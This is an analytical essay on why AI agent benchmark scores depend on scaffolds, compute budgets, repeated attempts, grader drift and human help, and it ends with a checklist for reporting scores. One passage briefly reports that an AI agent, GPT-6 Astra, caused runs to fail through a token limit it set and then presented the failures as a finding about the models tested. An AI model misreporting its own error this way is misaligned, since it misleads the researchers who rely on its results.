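Manus's 2.5% and Fable 5's 15.8% come from runs that differed in the model and in almost everything in the table, so comparing them cannot show how much the model contributed. Comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is more informative because both ran in the 2026 setup with the same scaffold and applications. Opus completed 20 projects and Fable completed 38, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Fable had three times the dollar limit, but the Center raised it because Fable costs more per token (the unit of text that models process and developers charge for), so the extra money probably bought little extra work.

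This comparison also roughly limits how much of the gain could come from the new setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1% in 2025, 13.7 points below Fable 5. If it would score no higher than Opus 4.8's 8.3% in the 2026 setup, better conditions would account for at most 6.2 of those points and the newer model for at least 7.5.

To replace this assumption with evidence, the team could run Sonnet 4.5 in the 2026 setup and Fable 5 in the 2025 setup. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the two missing runs:

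| | 2025 setup | 2026 setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5% (invented) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% (invented) | 15.8% |

In this example, the newer model adds 5.9 points in the old setup (43% of the total rise) and 10.8 points in the new one (79%). The shares can differ because a better model may also make better use of a larger budget, so neither is the single correct one. If the team could do only one of the two runs, Sonnet 4.5 in the 2026 setup would be the better choice because it would directly show what an older model gains from better conditions. Having three graders judge all 240 projects would take about 137 hours at the 2025 pace. More runs without the critic, or with a one-hour limit, would show which changes mattered.

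None of this appears on the public leaderboard. Scale Labs ranks the 2025 and 2026 runs in a single list, and its method description still gives a limit of $30 per task. Scale Labs also says it reports each agent's best result in any environment, which slightly favours models that had more than one try. For GPT-5, the list shows the 1.7% from the command line but not the 0.8% from computer use, although that difference of two projects may be chance.

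### What a larger computing budget buys

*Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, provides clearer evidence on computing budgets. It introduces a test with 91 tasks from four simulated office projects, each lasting several weeks. Agents produce work such as financial models and board presentations. The test's Elo rating combines a rubric score with pairwise comparisons of analysis and presentation.

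The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* lists some models several times, with different settings for how much they reason before they act. In December 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,796 points at its highest setting, 1,758 at the next and 1,681 at the third. The same model ranks second or tenth depending on the setting, and at the third setting it ranks below models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. If the ratings work like ordinary Elo, the 115-point gap means the highest setting would win about 66% of comparisons with the third.

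Some models gain more than others from extra computing. At the launch in June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote slightly more text per task than Claude Fable 5 (146,000 tokens against 139,000) but scored about 720 points lower. Cost per task varied about 800-fold, from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Fable 5. GLM-5.2 scored about 90 points below Opus 4.8 but cost less than a quarter as much.

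Even if every model gets the same budget, the comparison is not neutral, because researchers must choose whether to equalise dollars, tokens or hours. A dollar limit favours cheap models, a token limit does not account for their lower prices, and a time limit favours fast models. A dollar limit is the natural choice for advising buyers. To measure a model's best performance, researchers should set the limit high enough that agents rarely reach it, as the Center for AI Safety did with its 2026 budgets.

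### Different products, attempts and scaffolds in GDPval

On GDPval, the models worked through different interfaces. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its ordinary user interface to include a new feature for creating and analysing files. They gave OpenAI's models web search, a tool for running code and a large set of preinstalled software. The file feature may have helped Claude Opus 4.1 take first place, so the result is better evidence about Claude as a product than about the model alone.

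Artificial Analysis avoids this problem in GDPval-AA v2.1, its own version of the test, by running every model in one scaffold with a command line and web browsing. This is fairer for comparing models, although a common scaffold can still suit some models better than others. The RLI team instead uses the strongest industry scaffold for each family of models, which is closer to how people use them. A difference in score between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 then reflects both the models and their scaffolds.

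Repeated attempts can also raise a score. GDPval's main results count every attempt, but in the experiment with the formatting prompt, GPT-5 made four deliverables per task and an automated grader, also based on GPT-5, picked the best. If GPT-5 beat the professional 39% of the time and its attempts were independent, at least one of the four would win on 86% of tasks (1 − 0.61⁴), and a perfect grader would pick it. The actual gain was about 5 points, including the effect of the new prompt. Either the four attempts mostly failed on the same tasks or the grader chose badly, and probably both.

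A human expert might choose better, but the time spent checking would outweigh the benefit. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per check, inspecting four deliverables would take 436 minutes, longer than the 404 minutes an expert needs to do the task from scratch. Later checks would probably go faster because the expert would already know the task. Still, a best-of-four score means something very different if a person has to spend time choosing.

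### Whether a scaffold improves the work or only the grade

A scaffold can raise a score by improving the work or by fitting it to the grader's taste. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) examines this problem in presentations for corporate and investment banking, such as credit reviews and financing pitches. The paper studies a scaffold, which it calls a harness, around Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that can run on a bank's own servers. The scaffold does the financial calculations, supplies text templates and rejects numbers it cannot trace to its list of facts. Over eight rounds in September 2026, automated graders criticised 17 presentations and coding agents used the criticism to improve the scaffold.

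The authors then compared the scaffold's presentations with ones that the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote directly from a short prompt. In one comparison, they removed the slides and the recognisable marks of the templates, so that five automated graders saw only the text. The scaffold's versions scored 20.4 to 33.6 points higher out of 95, depending on the grader, and every grader preferred them on all 17 presentations. They scored between 4.7 points below and 0.8 points above what Claude Opus wrote without the scaffold. A leaderboard that listed these results only by model name would make Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus look about equally good at this work.

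Giving the small model a longer prompt, which described what the rubric rewarded and included an instruction to check its own work, did not close the gap. The scaffold's full presentations still led by 10.6 to 20.4 points out of 100.

However, grades also changed for the same presentations. Claude Sonnet gave one set an average of 86.8 points and, five days later, gave the same files 73.8. Gibert and colleagues could not find the cause, but the model's settings, tools or version may have changed. With full slides and the short prompt, the scaffold's advantage over the bare model was 8.5 to 16.9 points, so a shift of 13 points could hide most of such a gain or create a false one. A company that graded its old system one week and its new system the next might mistake more lenient grading for better presentations.

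Such a shift cannot explain the gap of 20 to 34 points, because graders scored all versions of the text together, in random order and without knowing where they came from. The smaller improvements are more doubtful. When Claude Opus graded unchanged presentations twice, the average moved by 1 to 2 points, so the authors estimate that changes of up to about 3 points could be noise. No change after the fourth round was larger than that.

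The large gap therefore seems to reflect a real difference in the text, but it is much less certain that bankers would value it as highly as the graders did. No banker rated the presentations, and the scaffold's versions had a median of 4,996 words against 2,061 for the bare model, so the graders may have rewarded length. The comparison was also uneven, because the developers had refined the scaffold for several rounds on these same 17 tasks, while the bare model got one attempt at each.

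The final presentations also contain long passages from ready-made templates, and Gibert and colleagues cannot tell how much of the text the model wrote. A banking practitioner's written feedback guided some of the changes. Human help can be built into the scaffold in this way, and it would not be included in a count of the hours people spend on each task. A better test would use new tasks, remove one part of the scaffold at a time and have bankers judge the results.

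### Who finds the context

Mazeika and colleagues cleaned the RLI briefs so that nobody would need information from elsewhere, which means people had already found the context before the agent started. The instruction not to ask questions removes a source of help, but it also prevents an agent from asking for clarification when a brief is unclear, as a good freelancer would. The RLI therefore cannot show whether an agent would notice missing information.

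GDPval's tasks are similarly complete. Graders rated 89% of the public ones as well specified, and reviewers confirmed that another member of the occupation could do each task with the material provided. GPT-5 did worse with shortened prompts, which is good evidence that complete instructions affect scores, because the experiment kept the tasks the same and removed only context. The experiment did not test how GPT-5 would have done if it could have asked a colleague for the missing details.

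AA-Briefcase leaves more of the search to the agent. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. Artificial Analysis worked out how many files an agent must read to meet each rubric criterion. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that could be met from the prompt alone and about 40% of those that required reading five or more files. Fable 5, the leader at launch, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks.

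Criteria that need more files may also require harder analysis, so the drop from 55% to 40% does not measure only the difficulty of finding context. Researchers could isolate that difficulty by giving one agent the full archive and another only the five files it needs. The test is also easier than office work in one respect, because each task starts without the agent's own earlier deliverables, so a mistake in the first week can't affect its work in the sixth.

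Kan and colleagues argue that GDPval is out of date because agents barely existed when OpenAI designed it, and they built GDPx to test agents. They understate what agents could do in 2025, since the models tested on GDPval already used tools, but GDPval does provide the context that an agent might otherwise have to find. The best model scores only 12% on GDPx. This is weak evidence that models struggle to find context, because the GDPx team also wanted tasks that the best models can rarely solve, and a model might fail these even with all the necessary files.

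Part of a system can also lower its score, as safety filters do when they block some models on GDPx. Kan and colleagues consider Meta's Muse Wonder Full the best available model for cybersecurity by a clear margin. This ranking describes what a customer can get from each product, which may differ from what the underlying models could do without filters.

### Choosing the jobs and correcting the work

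A person who chooses an agent's jobs can raise its success rate without changing the agent. If 30 of Fable 5's 38 successes on the RLI came from 60 projects of a few familiar kinds, someone who gave it only those 60 would see a success rate of 50% instead of 15.8%. The higher rate would be useful to a company that has only such jobs, but it would be misleading as a measure of how much freelance work Fable 5 can do.

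Researchers can also lower a score through their choice of tasks. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from Epoch AI's test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates this step. The 65% average therefore excludes the one task that AI could already do.

Nobody corrected the work in that test, and the results suggest it needed a lot of correction. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. If an employer had a researcher fix that mistake, the final report could be good, and the agent would get the credit if the score counted only finished reports.

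Human corrections matter more as tasks get longer. Fortune (2026) reports that early users of agents that run around the clock have to monitor them constantly. It quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who warns that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If steps fail independently and any error ruins the result, such a system would succeed 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If a person checks each step and repairs four out of five errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the success rate rises to 82% with the same model.

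Upwork tested the effect of human feedback on real jobs. *Can AI Agents Replace Freelancers?* (Yanakiev, 2026) reports that working with a human expert raised agents' completion rates by up to 70%. If this is a relative increase, an agent that completed 20% of jobs alone would complete 34% with help. Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that AI agents "aren't that agentic" and that the future of work lies in people and AI working together. Upwork makes its money from human freelancers, so it benefits from that conclusion. Its agents also got a second attempt along with the feedback. Testing a second attempt without feedback would show how much of the gain came from trying again.

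### What agents have earned in real markets

An agent that earns money from real customers has to find work and satisfy the buyer, but its earnings still depend on what people contributed. The available accounts of these earnings are mostly anecdotes from the agents' owners.

*My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, by a developer called agenthustler, describes a Claude Sonnet agent running on a small rented server that tried to earn money. It ran every two hours, building products and trying to promote them. In the first 23 days it earned nothing, and the discussion site Hacker News quietly hid its posts. By 7 April 2026, after 41 days and more than 200 runs, it had earned $6.74, or about three cents per run.

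To count the help, an owner could calculate net earnings:

revenue − computing cost − (hours of human help × hourly wage)

At $22 an hour, the average rate on the RLI, 18 minutes of the owner's time would cancel out the $6.74, even if the computing were free.

The owner's contribution may be essential even if it takes little time. In vesper_finch's *I Let an AI Agent Try to Make Money Autonomously*, the owner gives Claude $70 and states the division of labour in advance. The owner supplies bank accounts and creates accounts on other platforms, while the AI chooses the products, sets the prices and does the marketing. Describing the experiment this way is useful because it shows readers that the agent could not have been paid without a person.

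For an AI agent, collecting payment can be harder than doing the work. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes an agent that registered with seven job boards in one night. Its owner, Andy, received no money from any of them. One board sent a payment, but Andy's cryptocurrency account could not sign for it. On another, Superteam Earn, an agent can win a reward but only a human can claim it. Zero earnings in such a market are therefore poor evidence that the agent's work was bad.

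High earnings would be just as hard to interpret without more information. If an agent sells $5,000 of templates to its owner's 50,000 followers, much of the value may come from the audience the owner spent years building. A fair test would give several agents new accounts, the same starting money and no existing customers, and record every minute of human help.

### When only the whole system matters

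A buyer might reply that these distinctions are irrelevant. A company that orders a market report cares about quality, price and delivery time, and has no obvious reason to ask whether a model or a human editor corrected it. *Tendem* (2026), a paper by the developers of a service that combines AI with human workers, takes this view of customers and compares the service with AI agents and freelancers on quality, time and price.

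A score can leave out tools, budget and human help if buyers get the same system that the researchers tested, at a price that covers everything in it. The score is misleading if buyers have to supply some of the help themselves. Suppose one agent costs $100 per job and needs no help, while another costs $60 but needs two hours of help from an employee who costs $40 an hour. The second agent looks cheaper, but it costs $140 per job once the employee's time is included.

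The reply also fails when the supply of human help cannot grow with demand. If every job needs half an hour from an expert, 10,000 jobs a month need 5,000 hours of expert time, or about 30 full-time experts. A service that did well on a test of 100 jobs may be unable to hire that many.

The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to choose a model or predict how many people a profession will need. Both require separate results for the AI alone and for the AI with human help. *Tendem* also tests its agent without human help, but on public benchmarks. Measuring what the people add would require running the same agent alone on the same tasks as the full service.

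### What a score needs to state

A list of tools and budgets lets readers see that two scores come from different setups, but it can't tell them how much the difference matters. For that, someone has to run at least one of the systems in the other's setup. Before readers can even judge whether such a run is necessary, a published score needs to state:

- the exact model version, its reasoning setting and the date of the run
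- the scaffold and tools, including critic agents, templates and safety filters
- the limits on time and money, the average the agent actually used, and how often it reached a limit
- the number of attempts at each task, and who or what chose between them
- who prepared the brief and files, how long that took, and whether the agent could ask questions
- how the researchers or owner chose the tasks, and whether tasks the agent never attempted count as failures
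- how many minutes people spent monitoring, correcting or approving the work, and the score without that help
- who graded the work or, for an automated grader, its version and settings, along with repeated grades for some unchanged deliverables
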